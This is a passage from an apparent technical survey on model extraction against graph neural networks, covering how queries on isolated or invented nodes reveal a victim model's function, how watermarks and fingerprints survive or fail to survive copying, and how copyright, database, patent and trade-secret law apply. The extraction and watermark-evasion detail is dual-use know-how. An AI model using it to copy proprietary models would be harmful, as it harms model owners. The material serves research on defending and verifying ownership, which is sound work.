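When a model has a third layer, queries on isolated nodes can fail to distinguish two different functions. Suppose the first layer turns a single feature $x$ into two hidden values, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For an isolated node, at least one of them is zero, so a second-layer unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ gives the same output as one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$. Only a query with edges can distinguish the two units, because a node with both positive and negative neighbours can have $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ after averaging, which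 gives outputs of 1 and 2.

This blind spot requires more hidden units than features. Cora has 1,433 features and the victim's first layer had 128 units, so isolated nodes with suitable fractional and negative features can produce any combination of hidden values, unless some units are redundant. The OGB-Arxiv victim had 256 units for 128 features, so a blind spot is possible there, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much, since self-loop copies had the highest fidelity on that graph.

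### What isolated nodes leave out

Other architectures have trained parameters that affect only the way neighbours combine, and an isolated node can't reveal those.

A GAT layer takes a weighted average of a node's transformed vector and those of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1 and depend on trained attention parameters. An isolated node gets all the weight whatever those parameters are, so two models that differ only in their attention parameters agree on every isolated node. They can disagree when a node has a neighbour. Suppose a node's own score for class P minus its score for class Q is 1, and the same difference for its only neighbour is −2. A model that puts 90% of the weight on the node itself gets 0.7 and chooses P, while one that splits the weight evenly gets −0.5 and chooses Q. If the service returns soft labels, a single query with this two-node graph can show the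 attacker which of the two models it runs, because only a weight of 90% gives 0.7.

In the version of GraphSAGE that Shen and colleagues describe, the layer averages a node together with its neighbours, so isolated nodes reveal as much as they do for a GCN. A common alternative uses one weight matrix for the node and another for the average of its neighbours. An isolated node with a self-loop is its own only neighbour, so the layer computes $xW_{self} + xW_{neigh} = x(W_{self} + W_{neigh})$, and the answer depends only on the sum of the matrices. For such a node, weights of 3 and −1 give the same answer as 1 and 1, but for a node with feature 1 and a neighbour with feature 4, the first pair gives −1 and the second gives 5. The attacker may be able to separate the matrices by submitting the same isolated node without its self-loop, because software usually treats the average over no neighbours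 as zero, which leaves only $xW_{self}$.

*A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a quite different design, a layer with several parallel channels that each smooth the node vectors in their own way. If all channels share one weight matrix and the data are varied enough, the layer's output determines each channel's settings up to a rescaling. If each channel has its own matrix, one channel can make up for changes in another, so the output no longer determines their settings.

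| Victim | What isolated nodes with self-loops can reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, one layer | All differences between class weights | Nothing that affects a prediction |
| GCN, two layers | The perceptron's whole function, given exact soft labels | Nothing that affects a prediction |
| GCN, three or more layers | The perceptron's whole function, given exact soft labels | Effects of hidden values that only mixed neighbourhoods produce |
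| GAT | How the model transforms a node's own features | All attention parameters |
| GraphSAGE with two matrices | The sum of the two matrices | How much each contributes |
| Graph isomorphism network | The perceptron, with its first weights scaled by an unknown factor | How much a node counts relative to its neighbours |

The table includes the graph isomorphism network because it multiplies a node's own vector by a trained number before adding the neighbours' vectors. On an isolated node, an attacker can't distinguish the effect of that number from the effect of larger weights in the next step.

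StealGNN's results partly fit this pattern. On the Computers dataset, self-loop queries lowered fidelity much more for copies of GAT and GraphSAGE than for copies of GCN. But the surrogate was always a GCN, which has no attention parameters, so it could not have learned the GAT's attention weights from any query. It still matched the GAT victim on 94% of Cora's test nodes, which suggests that attention changed few of that victim's labels.

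### Weights trained without edges

There is independent evidence that a GNN does not need edges during training. In *Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained plain perceptrons on node features and added averaging over neighbours only at test time. They describe the result as a GNN trained with every edge removed except the self-loops. A StealGNN surrogate trained on self-loop graphs also learns without edges between different nodes.

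| Test accuracy, % | Cora | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, trained and tested with edges | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| Perceptron, trained and tested without edges | 55.3 | 63.1 |
| Perceptron weights, tested with edges | 75.9 | 78.1 |

The second and third rows use the same weights, so the gain of 15 to 21 points comes entirely from the averaging. On OGB-Arxiv, perceptron weights inserted into the APPNP architecture reached 63.3%, above the perceptron's 53.9% but below the 69.2% of APPNP trained normally. Yang and colleagues suspect that larger graphs have more complex relations between inputs and labels. For architectures like GAT, whose averaging has its own parameters, they suggest further training with the edges included.

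These experiments only partly explain StealGNN's success. The perceptrons learned from real features and true labels, so the results show that a model can learn without edges, but not that it can learn from invented features. The experiments also measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

### From invented graphs to real ones

Fidelity is always measured on a particular set of inputs. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of recovering networks by inducing hardware faults, describes a functionally equivalent copy as one with a fidelity of 1 on every input distribution, whereas an ordinary extraction attack aims for high fidelity on one. A data-free attacker trains the copy on a generator's graphs and hopes for fidelity on a different distribution. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes these graphs as structurally valid but distinct in distribution from the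 private data.

On Cora, the invented feature vectors are far from the real ones. A paper that contains 16 of the 1,433 listed words has a feature vector with a Euclidean length of 4. An invented vector whose values have a typical magnitude of 0.4 has a length of about 15 and, if the signs are random, is nearly orthogonal to any given real vector.

What an attacker can learn from an answer also depends on how far the query is from the training data. Yang and colleagues extend an earlier result on perceptrons to GNNs, showing that as a node's features move further from the training data in a fixed direction, the output approaches a straight line. The proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks trained for regression. If trained classifiers behave similarly, distant queries reveal the slope of that line and little about how the function curves near the features of real papers.

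A copy trained on invented nodes could miss rules that matter for real papers. Suppose a hidden unit in the victim adds up the features for five particular words, subtracts 4.5 and applies ReLU. Among real papers, it is active only for those that contain all five words. If invented features were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about one invented node in 123,000 would activate it, so an attacker with 125,000 labels would expect to see its effect about once. A victim that relied on many such rules could disagree with its copy on a large share of real papers even though the two matched on nearly every invented node.

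A one-layer model can't do this because it uses the same weights for every input. The weight for a word is the same in every paper that contains it, so 1,433 answers determine the model's response to all $2^{1433}$ possible combinations of words. A deeper network can contain special cases, but each takes up some of its capacity, and a network trained on 140 papers has had few examples to learn them from. Transfer from artificial to real graphs therefore depends on how simple the victim's function is. The GCN victims on Cora seem to have learned fairly simple functions, since even untrained random graphs gave 82% fidelity there, compared with 64% on Computers.

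The queries also have to cover every class. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that data-free copies can match those made with real data when the synthetic queries cover a graph's classes well. If the victim never returns one of its classes during the attack, the surrogate has no examples of that class and will misclassify nearly every node in it.

Homophily helps a copy that matches the victim on isolated nodes also match it on connected ones. Suppose the victim and the copy are both two-layer GCNs that give the same hard label to every possible isolated node. In a real graph, each model scores a node by adding up the scores of its neighbourhood with positive weights. If all members of the neighbourhood would get the same label when isolated, given their features after the first averaging, that class scores highest in every term of the sum and therefore in the total. Both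 models then predict that class, however confident each of them is.

In a mixed neighbourhood confidence matters, and hard labels don't reveal it. Take the two hidden values from before, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Suppose the victim's score is the first minus the second, and the copy's is five times the first minus the second. A positive score means P and a negative one means Q. The two models agree on every isolated node with a nonzero feature. On a chain of four nodes they don't:

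| Node | Feature | After first averaging | Victim's score | Copy's score | Victim's label | Copy's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.63 | 2.48 | 12.42 | P | P |
| 2 | 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 9.59 | P | P |
| 3 | −4 | −1.63 | −1.48 | 0.69 | Q | P |
| 4 | −4 | −3.63 | −2.48 | −2.48 | Q | Q |

Node 3 is on the border between the two groups, and in the copy its one positive neighbour outweighs everything else. The copy has perfect fidelity on isolated nodes but 75% fidelity on this graph. More self-loop queries with hard labels would never reveal the error, but queries with edges could. This is a better reason to use StealGNN's other two edge constructions than the variety of graphs they produce.

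Mixed neighbourhoods are common in real graphs. In Cora, 81% of edges join papers of the same class, and an average paper has 3.9 neighbours. If neighbours were independent, all of them would share the paper's class about 44% of the time. On Computers, with about 37 neighbours per product, the figure would be 2% even if 90% of edges joined products of the same class. The first averaging makes neighbours more alike, so the true condition holds more often than these figures suggest, and in most other cases the majority of neighbours still determines the prediction. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, data-free attacks also stayed competitive on heterophilic graphs, so homophily makes copying easier but isn't required.

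### When the service returns embeddings

Of the answers a service can return, only embeddings expose the model's representations directly. Suppose a service returns the first layer's output from a GCN with 128 hidden units. Querying an isolated node with one-hot features then reveals every positive entry in a row of $W_1$, with zeros in place of the negative ones. If the service accepts negative features, submitting −1 instead of 1 reveals the negative entries. For Cora, 2,866 nodes would give all 183,424 first-layer weights, including the order and scale of the hidden units, which no set of labels can determine. An embedding from a deeper layer would be harder to decode.

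Shen and colleagues treated the different answers a service might return as different levels of attacker knowledge, and tested both full embeddings and two-dimensional maps made from them. They trained a surrogate to produce a vector for each node close to the one the service returned. For a graph isomorphism network trained on PubMed, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.906 with embeddings and 0.846 with the map.

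Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, made more use of each answer. They also pushed the surrogate's vector for a node away from the vectors of other nodes, and they trained the surrogate on altered versions of the query graph, which required no extra queries. Their method outperformed that of Shen and colleagues with less than half as many queries. The accuracy of one surrogate, a copy of a graph isomorphism network trained on Amazon photo products, rose by 36.8 percentage points.

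Both groups queried with real nodes from the same dataset as the victim's training graph, so their scores don't show what a data-free attacker would achieve. A surrogate trained on embeddings outputs only embeddings, so Podhajski and colleagues had to train a separate classifier on top of it, using the true labels of their query nodes. A data-free attacker's invented nodes have no true labels. If the service returns only embeddings, the attacker can copy the representation but has nothing to connect it to the classes.

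### Why the training graphs are a separate target

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Training Graphs from Graph Neural Networks*, did recover private graphs, with an attack they call GraphSteal. First released in November 2024, it targets models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic graphs, on an auxiliary dataset similar to the private one.
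2. The attacker adjusts the input noise so that the generated graphs resemble the victim's training graphs more closely.
3. From these candidates, the attacker uses the victim's parameters to select the ones most likely to have been in the training set.

The last step relies on a mathematical connection between a trained network's parameters and its training examples. GraphSteal therefore needs the victim's architecture and exact parameters, which a query service keeps private. It also needs real graphs from a similar source. Lin and colleagues consider this realistic because companies release trained models and many molecules are public, but StealGNN's attacker is in a different situation.

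Running GraphSteal on a StealGNN copy probably wouldn't get around this. The copy's parameters came from training on invented graphs, so the mathematical connection would lead back to those graphs and not to the victim's data. A copied function does contain general patterns. In the one-layer Cora model, the weights show how strongly each word counts towards each subject, which is information about the training papers as a group and doesn't identify the individual papers or who cited whom.

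### What "leaking representations" can mean

If "learned representations" in the survey by Zhao and colleagues means the victim's internal vectors, StealGNN is no evidence that they leak, because Zhuang and colleagues compared only labels. On Cora, the victim and the copy agreed on 93.8% of test nodes, but the victim had three layers of 128 units and the copy had two layers of 256, so their vectors had different numbers of entries. The vectors might still encode similar information, but testing that would require comparing them, which Zhuang and colleagues didn't do.

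The vulnerability comes from answering arbitrary inputs with a function that relatively few observations can determine, and logistic regression has the same weakness. Learned representations do not seem to be the source. A one-layer GCN has no hidden vectors, yet it is the easiest model in this section to copy, since 1,433 soft labels are enough to reproduce its behaviour exactly. Hidden layers make extraction harder.

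The claim holds if it means that the victim's function leaks. Keeping the training graphs secret doesn't prevent this, because the isolated-node derivation doesn't use them. But the provider can partly control how much each query leaks. For a one-layer Cora model, one isolated node yields six differences between weights if the service returns probabilities, and at most 2.81 bits if it returns only a class.

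## Proving that a model was copied

An owner who can't prevent extraction may still be able to show afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. The owner can train a watermark, a hidden behaviour, into the model before selling access to it, or look for a fingerprint, a pattern that the model's outputs already contain. Either one works as evidence only if it appears in copies but not in independently trained models.

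### Planting and checking a watermark

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks by Random Graphs* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2020) uses a random graph as the secret. Its nodes have random features, mostly zeros with some ones, and the owner gives each node a random label. The owner trains the model on this trigger graph alongside the normal data until it has memorised the labels. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the trigger graph and counts how many of the returned labels match the assigned ones.

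An unmarked model can match the labels only by chance, on about $1/C$ of the nodes if there are $C$ classes. In the experiments, unmarked models matched 8% to 18% of the nodes on Cora, which has seven classes, and 28% to 35% on PubMed, which has three. Marked models usually matched every node when the trigger graph had no edges. Edges made the labels harder to memorise because they mix the features of unrelated nodes. The watermark lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on Cora and 2.3 on PubMed.

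*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas et al., 2021) puts the trigger in the features of ordinary nodes. The owner picks a random share of the nodes, sets some of their features to the same fixed value, relabels the nodes with a target class and trains the model on them. If a suspect model predicts the target class whenever the pattern is present, it probably learned to do so from the owner's model. The method doesn't change the graph's edges, so it also suits transductive models. For models that classify whole graphs, the trigger is a small random subgraph.

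### How a copy loses the watermark

Zhao, Wu and Zhang tested their watermark against fine-tuning, in which a thief who has the model's weights trains it further. After 30 more passes through the data, models for Cora still matched at least 97% of the trigger labels. A watermark is harder to preserve through extraction because the surrogate starts from its own random weights and learns only from the victim's answers, so it can learn the hidden behaviour only if a query triggers it.

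A small calculation shows how rarely invented graphs would contain a feature trigger. Suppose the generator's features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the trigger sets $k$ particular features to 0.99. A given feature exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.05, so all $k$ do with probability $0.05^k$. The last column uses a much looser standard, under which the features only have to be positive. An attacker who collects 125,000 node labels, as in StealGNN's Type III attack, should expect this many hits:

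| Features in the trigger | Nodes with all of them above 0.9 | Nodes with all of them positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 122 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.12 |

Zhao and colleagues used a trigger of 20 features when they retested this watermark in their benchmark. Even by the looser standard, the attacker has only about an 11% chance of generating that trigger once. Attackers who query real nodes can miss a trigger too. Song and colleagues, whose attacker can query only a few real nodes, report that watermark triggers don't transfer to the copies.

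But a surrogate can learn a trigger even if none of its training queries contained the whole pattern. If the victim gives each of the 20 features its own weight, as a one-layer GCN must, a surrogate that learns those weights also learns their combined effect. The calculation above applies only if the victim responds to the whole pattern rather than to its parts. Whether the watermark survives extraction therefore depends on how the victim happened to store it. The random-graph watermark is more fragile because the victim memorises an unrelated label for each node, which leaves no common pattern for an approximate copy to learn.

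### The joint test on Computers

Zhao and colleagues ran twelve extraction attacks against models protected by four watermarks, and then checked each surrogate for the watermark. Three of the attacks were data-free: altered versions of StealGNN's Types I, II and III, none of which uses the victim's gradients. BackdoorWM is the feature trigger and RandomWM is the random graph. SurviveWM comes from *Making Watermark Survive Model Extraction Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Zhang, Chen and He. ImperceptibleWM is a 2024 method that adjusts the model's internal representations. On Computers, the percentages of watermark checks that succeeded were:

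| Watermark | Victim | Surrogates, all attacks | Data-free, Type I | Data-free, Type II | Data-free, Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100 | 59.2 | 63.3 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| RandomWM | 100 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| SurviveWM | 100 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Computers graph has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%, and SurviveWM's 10.0% is therefore no evidence of copying. The same happened on other graphs, where Type I copies scored 6.9% with 15 classes, 12.1% with eight and 34.6% with three, all close to chance.

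The 100% result on the victim models is less reliable for some methods than for others, and a copy can inherit little of a watermark that is weak in the victim. In the benchmark's separate test of protected models, SurviveWM's median score on seven graphs was only 21.8%, and RandomWM's was 72.0%.

BackdoorWM did best, but across the benchmark's ten graphs, data-free copies retained between 0% of its watermark (on CiteSeer) and 100% (on Cora). Part of this variation reflects how good the copies were. On Computers, the Type II copies kept 16.7% of the watermark and agreed with their victims on only 46.5% of ordinary nodes, compared with 71.9% for Type I copies. More queries and more detailed answers didn't reliably help the owner. On RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM's score stayed between 0% and 5.9% for every combination of three query budgets and three kinds of answer.

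According to the benchmark's text, ImperceptibleWM fell to zero in every data-free attack, but the paper's PubMed table lists 66.7%, 100% and 66.7%. PubMed has only three classes, so a few runs could produce such scores by chance.

### What score would count as proof

A watermark doesn't have to survive intact. Suppose the trigger graph has 50 nodes with independent random labels from ten classes. An innocent model matches each node with probability 0.1, and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

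| Matches out of 50 | Score | Chance that an innocent model does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 23% |
| 15 | 30% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 18 | 36% | less than 1 in a million |

By this measure, a copy that retained only 36% of the random labels would be strong evidence against the copy's owner, but the 14.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured for RandomWM would be worthless as evidence.

BackdoorWM's 59.2% is harder to judge because the matches may not be independent. The benchmark places the trigger on about 1% of the labelled nodes, or roughly ten nodes on Computers. An innocent model that guessed each label independently would match at least six of the ten about once in 7,000 tries. But all ten nodes carry the same pattern and the same target label, so an innocent model that happens to associate the pattern's 20 features with that class may match on all ten.

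On Cora, every reported average and spread for BackdoorWM is consistent with each run scoring either 0% or 100%. A single trigger node would produce such scores, and 1% of Cora's 140 labelled papers is 1.4. An independently trained model would also score 100% if it gave that node the target label, so the watermark's 100% survival on Cora in the Type II attack is weak evidence of copying.

The owner should compare the suspect model's watermark score with the scores of models that other people trained independently on similar data. For BackdoorWM, Zhao and colleagues compared against a freshly initialised model, which scored 2.0% on Computers. An untrained model hasn't learned any relationship between features and labels, so its score doesn't show how a competitor's trained model would respond to the trigger. The owner would need to train several unmarked models, preferably with different architectures,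 and choose a target class that none of them associates with the trigger. Checking the same nodes without the trigger would also help, because a model that gives every node the target label passes the watermark test regardless of who trained it.

### Retests under the original conditions

The authors of both BackdoorWM and SurviveWM had reported that their watermarks survive extraction, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests under conditions closer to the original ones. For BackdoorWM, a student with the victim's architecture learned from the victim's soft labels on half of the real test nodes. These are the median watermark scores over five runs:

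| Graph | Victim | Student | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 90.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
| Photo | 87.5 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| PubMed | 100 | 100 | 20.0 |
| CiteSeer | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| RomanEmpire | 100 | 0 | 7.3 |

The watermark can clearly transfer, but not on every graph. On Computers, two of the five victims had collapsed and gave every node the same label, so their students' high scores don't indicate a real transfer. The students of the other three scored 80%, 70% and 30%. The contrast between PubMed and CiteSeer is also less striking than it looks. If each run again had one trigger node, a median of 100% means only that at least three of the five students matched it.

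SurviveWM was originally a watermark for graph classification. Its training includes the soft nearest neighbour loss, which watermarking methods typically use to make the model process marked and ordinary inputs with the same internal features, so that a copy can't learn to handle one without the other. This assumes that the attacker's queries activate the shared features.

On MSRC-9, a dataset from the original paper, the victim models recognised 88.2% of the marked graphs. Copies made by the nine attacks that used real data recognised between 0% and 14.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The watermark survived best in copies made by the three data-free attacks, although these were the least likely to contain it. They recognised 47.1%, 41.2% and 47.1% of the marked graphs. The three attacks differed here in the surrogate's architecture.

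Zhao and colleagues suggest that SurviveWM's training moves the watermark into a region of inputs that artificial graphs also reach. They didn't test this directly, and it can't be true in general, because data-free copies of SurviveWM victims scored no better than guessing on the Computers dataset. The MSRC-9 result does show that a copy made with artificial graphs can carry a watermark. The percentages are consistent with a test on 17 marked graphs, so 47.1% would be eight matches. A model that wasn't copied and guessed independently on each graph would get at least eight matches about once in 2,000 tries.

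The original paper's measure is more lenient, and counts a watermark as effective when the suspect scores higher than both an unmarked model and a random one. If all three were equally likely to score highest, an innocent suspect would pass a third of the time. Across all twelve attacks on MSRC-9, surrogates passed 42% of the time, barely above that rate. The data-free copies, however, passed in all ten runs of each attack.

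Other designs try to avoid secret triggers. *WGLE* (2025) can use the owner's unmodified training graph as the trigger graph. It hides a string of bits in a quantity called the LDDE, which the verifier computes for selected edges from the suspect model's predictions. According to the paper, the watermark should be robust to extraction because the trigger graph is ordinary training data. That argument is weaker against a data-free attacker, who doesn't query the model with similar data. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) instead makes the explanations of the model's predictions resemble one another to a degree statistically unlikely in an unmarked model.

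### Fingerprints and the 48 percent

A fingerprint requires no change to training, so an owner can take one from a model that is already in service. The simplest kind is a list of the model's answers to chosen queries. The benchmark's example, Integrity, comes from a 2024 paper by Wu, Yuan and colleagues on checking that a model in the cloud still behaves as it should. The owner records the model's answers on selected nodes and later repeats the queries, and even one changed answer is informative for this check.

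On Computers, the surrogates agreed with the recorded answers 48.0% of the time on average, over 120 runs. The victim's 100% is true by definition because the fingerprint is compared with itself. The surrogates' score mostly measures how good the copies were, since they agreed with the victim on nearly the same share of ordinary test nodes, 51.0% averaged over the twelve attacks. The average hides large differences between attacks, from 79.4% for one that used real data to about 11% for each of the data-free ones.

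Those data-free copies matched the fingerprinted victims on only 22% to 25% of ordinary nodes, so the attacks had largely failed. Fingerprinting leaves the victim's parameters unchanged, so it shouldn't have made extraction harder. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why these attacks failed here when most of them worked against watermarked models. The 11% is therefore weak evidence about whether a successful data-free copy would match the fingerprint.

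The benchmark gives no score for independent models to compare with the 48%. However, Wu and colleagues trained a shadow-graph surrogate in 2022 without any queries, and it agreed with its victim on 79% of Cora's nodes. If independent models can reach such levels, 48% doesn't justify an accusation of copying. An owner would need queries on which copies usually agree with the victim but independent models usually don't. GNNFingers, a 2024 framework by You, Jiang and colleagues, also builds its fingerprint from the model's outputs, but the benchmark didn't test it.

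### Comparing embeddings

Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023), in *GrOVe*, looked for a fingerprint in the embeddings that some services return. Simple distances between embeddings didn't separate copies from independent models, so they trained a classifier to do it:

1. The verifier trains several surrogates of the victim and several independent models.
2. All of them process the same verification graph, and the verifier records the squared difference between each model's embedding and the victim's, entry by entry, for every node.
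3. The classifier learns to tell differences that come from surrogates from those that come from independent models.
4. The verifier repeats the comparison for the suspect, and declares it a copy if the classifier judges more than half of its node embeddings similar to the victim's.

The classifier labeled about 90% of the embeddings from copies as similar to the victim's, compared with about 10% of those from independent models. It missed no copies in the main tests. The false positive rate was 3.4% on a graph of Amazon photo products, 2.2% on ACM, a graph of research papers, and 0.2% or less on four other graphs. The test was demanding because the independent models were trained on the same data as the victim, as an honest competitor's model might be if the dataset were public.

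A thief could also prune the copy, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Pruning defeated the basic classifier, but adding pruned models to the classifier's training data restored detection up to the point where pruning lowered the copy's accuracy by more than five points.

When copies are rare, most accusations can be false even if the error rate is low. Suppose an owner checks 100 rival models and one of them is a copy. With no missed copies and a 3.4% false-accusation rate, the owner would expect one correct accusation and about 3.4 wrong ones. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, GrOVe had a false-accusation rate of 0.4% but caught only 74% of the copies. At those rates, about a third of the accusations in this example would be wrong.

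All the copies in the original tests came from Shen and colleagues' attack, which uses real data and trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's embeddings. StealGNN trains the surrogate on class labels, so its embeddings need not match the victim's. Suppose the victim's embedding of a node is (3, 0), and a copy computes the same function with its two hidden units in the opposite order. The copy's embedding is (0, 3), so the squared differences are 9 and 9, although the models behave identically. If the two models have different numbers of units, as in StealGNN's experiments on Cora, the comparison can't be made. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that GrOVe could miss copies made by low-fidelity attacks. It might also miss a label-trained copy with high fidelity.

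CREDIT, which Bolin Shen, Cheng and colleagues released in 2026, offers certified verification for neural networks in general. The certificate is a mathematical guarantee about the test's errors, and it holds only if the suspect model and the attack satisfy its assumptions. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CREDIT, tested CREDIT on surrogates of models that classify whole graphs. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random copy above a random innocent model, was 0.778 on ENZYMES and 0.750 on PROTEINS, where guessing would give 0.5. These scores limit how often the method could help an owner, but they don't contradict the certificate, because a cautious threshold can keep false accusations rare while missing many copies.

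### What the suspect has to hand over

The tests differ in how much cooperation they require:

| Test | What the verifier submits | What the suspect must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Random-graph watermark | The secret trigger graph | Hard labels |
| Feature-trigger watermark | Nodes carrying the trigger | Hard labels |
| WGLE | The trigger graph, often the training graph | Predictions for all its nodes |
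| Integrity | The selected fingerprint nodes | Hard labels |
| GrOVe | A graph from the same source as the victim's data | Embeddings, and the model itself for inspection |

GrOVe needs access to the suspect's model because a thief could otherwise disguise its embeddings with a simple transformation before returning them. Waheed and colleagues propose that all owners register a timestamped cryptographic commitment to their model before deploying it. In a dispute, a trusted third party checks that the accuser's model is older and that the suspect has submitted the model it uses. If the victim's service returns only labels, the verifier also needs access to the internals of the victim's model.

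The owner can run the label-based tests through an ordinary customer account, but only if the suspect's service accepts graphs from outside. Even then, the service might reject unusual inputs, as it might for a data-free attacker. For example, a check that allows only zeros and ones would reject a trigger that sets word features to 0.99. Zhao, Wu and Zhang instead filled their trigger graph with zeros and ones to match this kind of data. If a thief uses the copy only in private, the owner has no service to query.

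## What intellectual-property law protects in a graph model

Proving that a model was copied helps its owner only if the copying broke a law or a contract. Suppose a payments company trains a GNN to spot fraudulent accounts and sells access to it. A rival opens an account and submits 500 invented graphs of 250 nodes each, as many as StealGNN's Type III attack uses. The rival trains a surrogate on the 125,000 labels returned, then sells the surrogate to the company's customers.

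No court appears to have ruled on such a case, and no reported lawsuit appears to concern a copied GNN. Zhao and colleagues say in their survey that the legal implications of model extraction "remain underexplored". The nearest guidance comes from statutes and from judgments about software and databases, and how they apply depends on what the rival took:

| Item | Did the rival get it? | Law that might cover it |
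|---|---|---|
| Program code | No | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Trained weights | No, the surrogate has its own | Trade secrets |
| Training records | No | Trade secrets, EU database right |
| Labels for the invented graphs | Yes, 125,000 of them | Contract |
| The way the model classifies accounts | Yes, approximately | Patents, trade secrets, contract |

### Copyright

American copyright covers original works such as books, films and program code. Section 102(b) of the copyright statute (*17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright*, 1990) excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" that a work describes or embodies. The US Copyright Office's circular *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* adds formulas and algorithms to the list. A GNN's rule for assigning fraud labels to payments is a method in this sense, so copyright does not protect it, however much it cost to develop.

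The distinction goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The Court said that copyright could protect the explanation, but only a patent, if anything, could protect the use of the system (passage reproduced in *Limitations on Copyrightability*, a CALI law textbook chapter).

The company has copyright in its program code, but the rival copied none of it, having never seen the code and written its own from published GNN methods. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, by contrast, competitors copied 84% of the web code of Compulife, which sells software for comparing life-insurance prices. Judge Brasher (2024) explained that this figure included a lot of material that copyright doesn't protect, and that the copied lines the trial court considered protectable came to 27 out of 347. He sent the claim back because the trial court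 had not considered the arrangement of the code as a whole.

The labels are no better a basis for a claim. A word like "fraud" is too obvious to be original, and Brasher rejected protection for the variable name "BirthYear" for that reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, likewise treats names and addresses in a telephone directory as facts that nobody can copyright. A collection of facts can be original in its selection or arrangement, but here the rival selected and arranged the graphs.

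The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), holding that copyright does not cover a program's functionality. A competitor had studied how a statistics package behaved and written a program that gave the same outputs for the same inputs, without seeing the source code. This is probably the closest case to GNN extraction, although a surrogate model learns the behaviour from examples, without a programmer having to work it out.

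### Training data and the database right

Copyright claims over AI often concern the data used to train a model. In September 2026, the Association of Corporate Counsel alleged that a competitor had trained an AI tool on the association's proprietary materials, according to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*. The payments company can't make that claim, or one for leaked or stolen data, because the rival never had any of the company's records.

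The EU's Database Directive of 1996 protects some collections of facts that copyright does not. Someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Repeated extraction of small parts can also infringe. The company's transaction records might qualify, but the rival extracted none of them.

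The labels didn't exist until the rival submitted its graphs, and the Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent on creating data does not count towards the required investment. The weights are also unlikely to qualify as a database, because the directive requires independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing alone. The owner would have a better argument if the rival had used link stealing to recover many real connections between accounts.

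### Patents

A patent can protect what a model does, even against competitors who invent the same thing independently. The company wouldn't have to prove copying, only that the surrogate carries out every element of the patent's claim.

Patent infringement is difficult to show with a surrogate. Kipf and Welling published the GCN in 2016, so the patent claim would have to cover something newer, such as a particular way of building graphs from payments. If it covered a training method, the rival could avoid infringing by training on generated graphs instead. If it covered an architecture, the rival could choose a different one. StealGNN's surrogates lost little fidelity in most tests when their architecture differed from the target's.

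American courts also reject many software patents. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases rejected claims that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. Companies still sue over AI patents, and Law360's *Eve Legal Accused By AI.Law Of Infringing AI Drafting Tech* describes a June 2026 suit over using AI to generate legal documents. A patent also requires the owner to publish the invention, which ends trade secret protection for the published part.

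### Trade secrets

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026) say companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because AI technologies have so little other protection. Under federal law (*Definitions*, 18 U.S.C. § 1839, 2021), a trade secret can be almost any business or technical information, including a method, if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret.

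The statute prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The definition expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition.

The company's weights and records could easily qualify as secrets, but the rival has neither. It is less clear whether the model's overall behaviour qualifies, because any customer can buy the label for any one graph. The Compulife litigation raised a similar problem. Compulife kept its insurance rates in an encrypted database but let the public request individual quotes on a website, and its competitors had someone collect millions of them automatically. The first trial judge ruled that collecting the quotes could not be misappropriation because each one was public.

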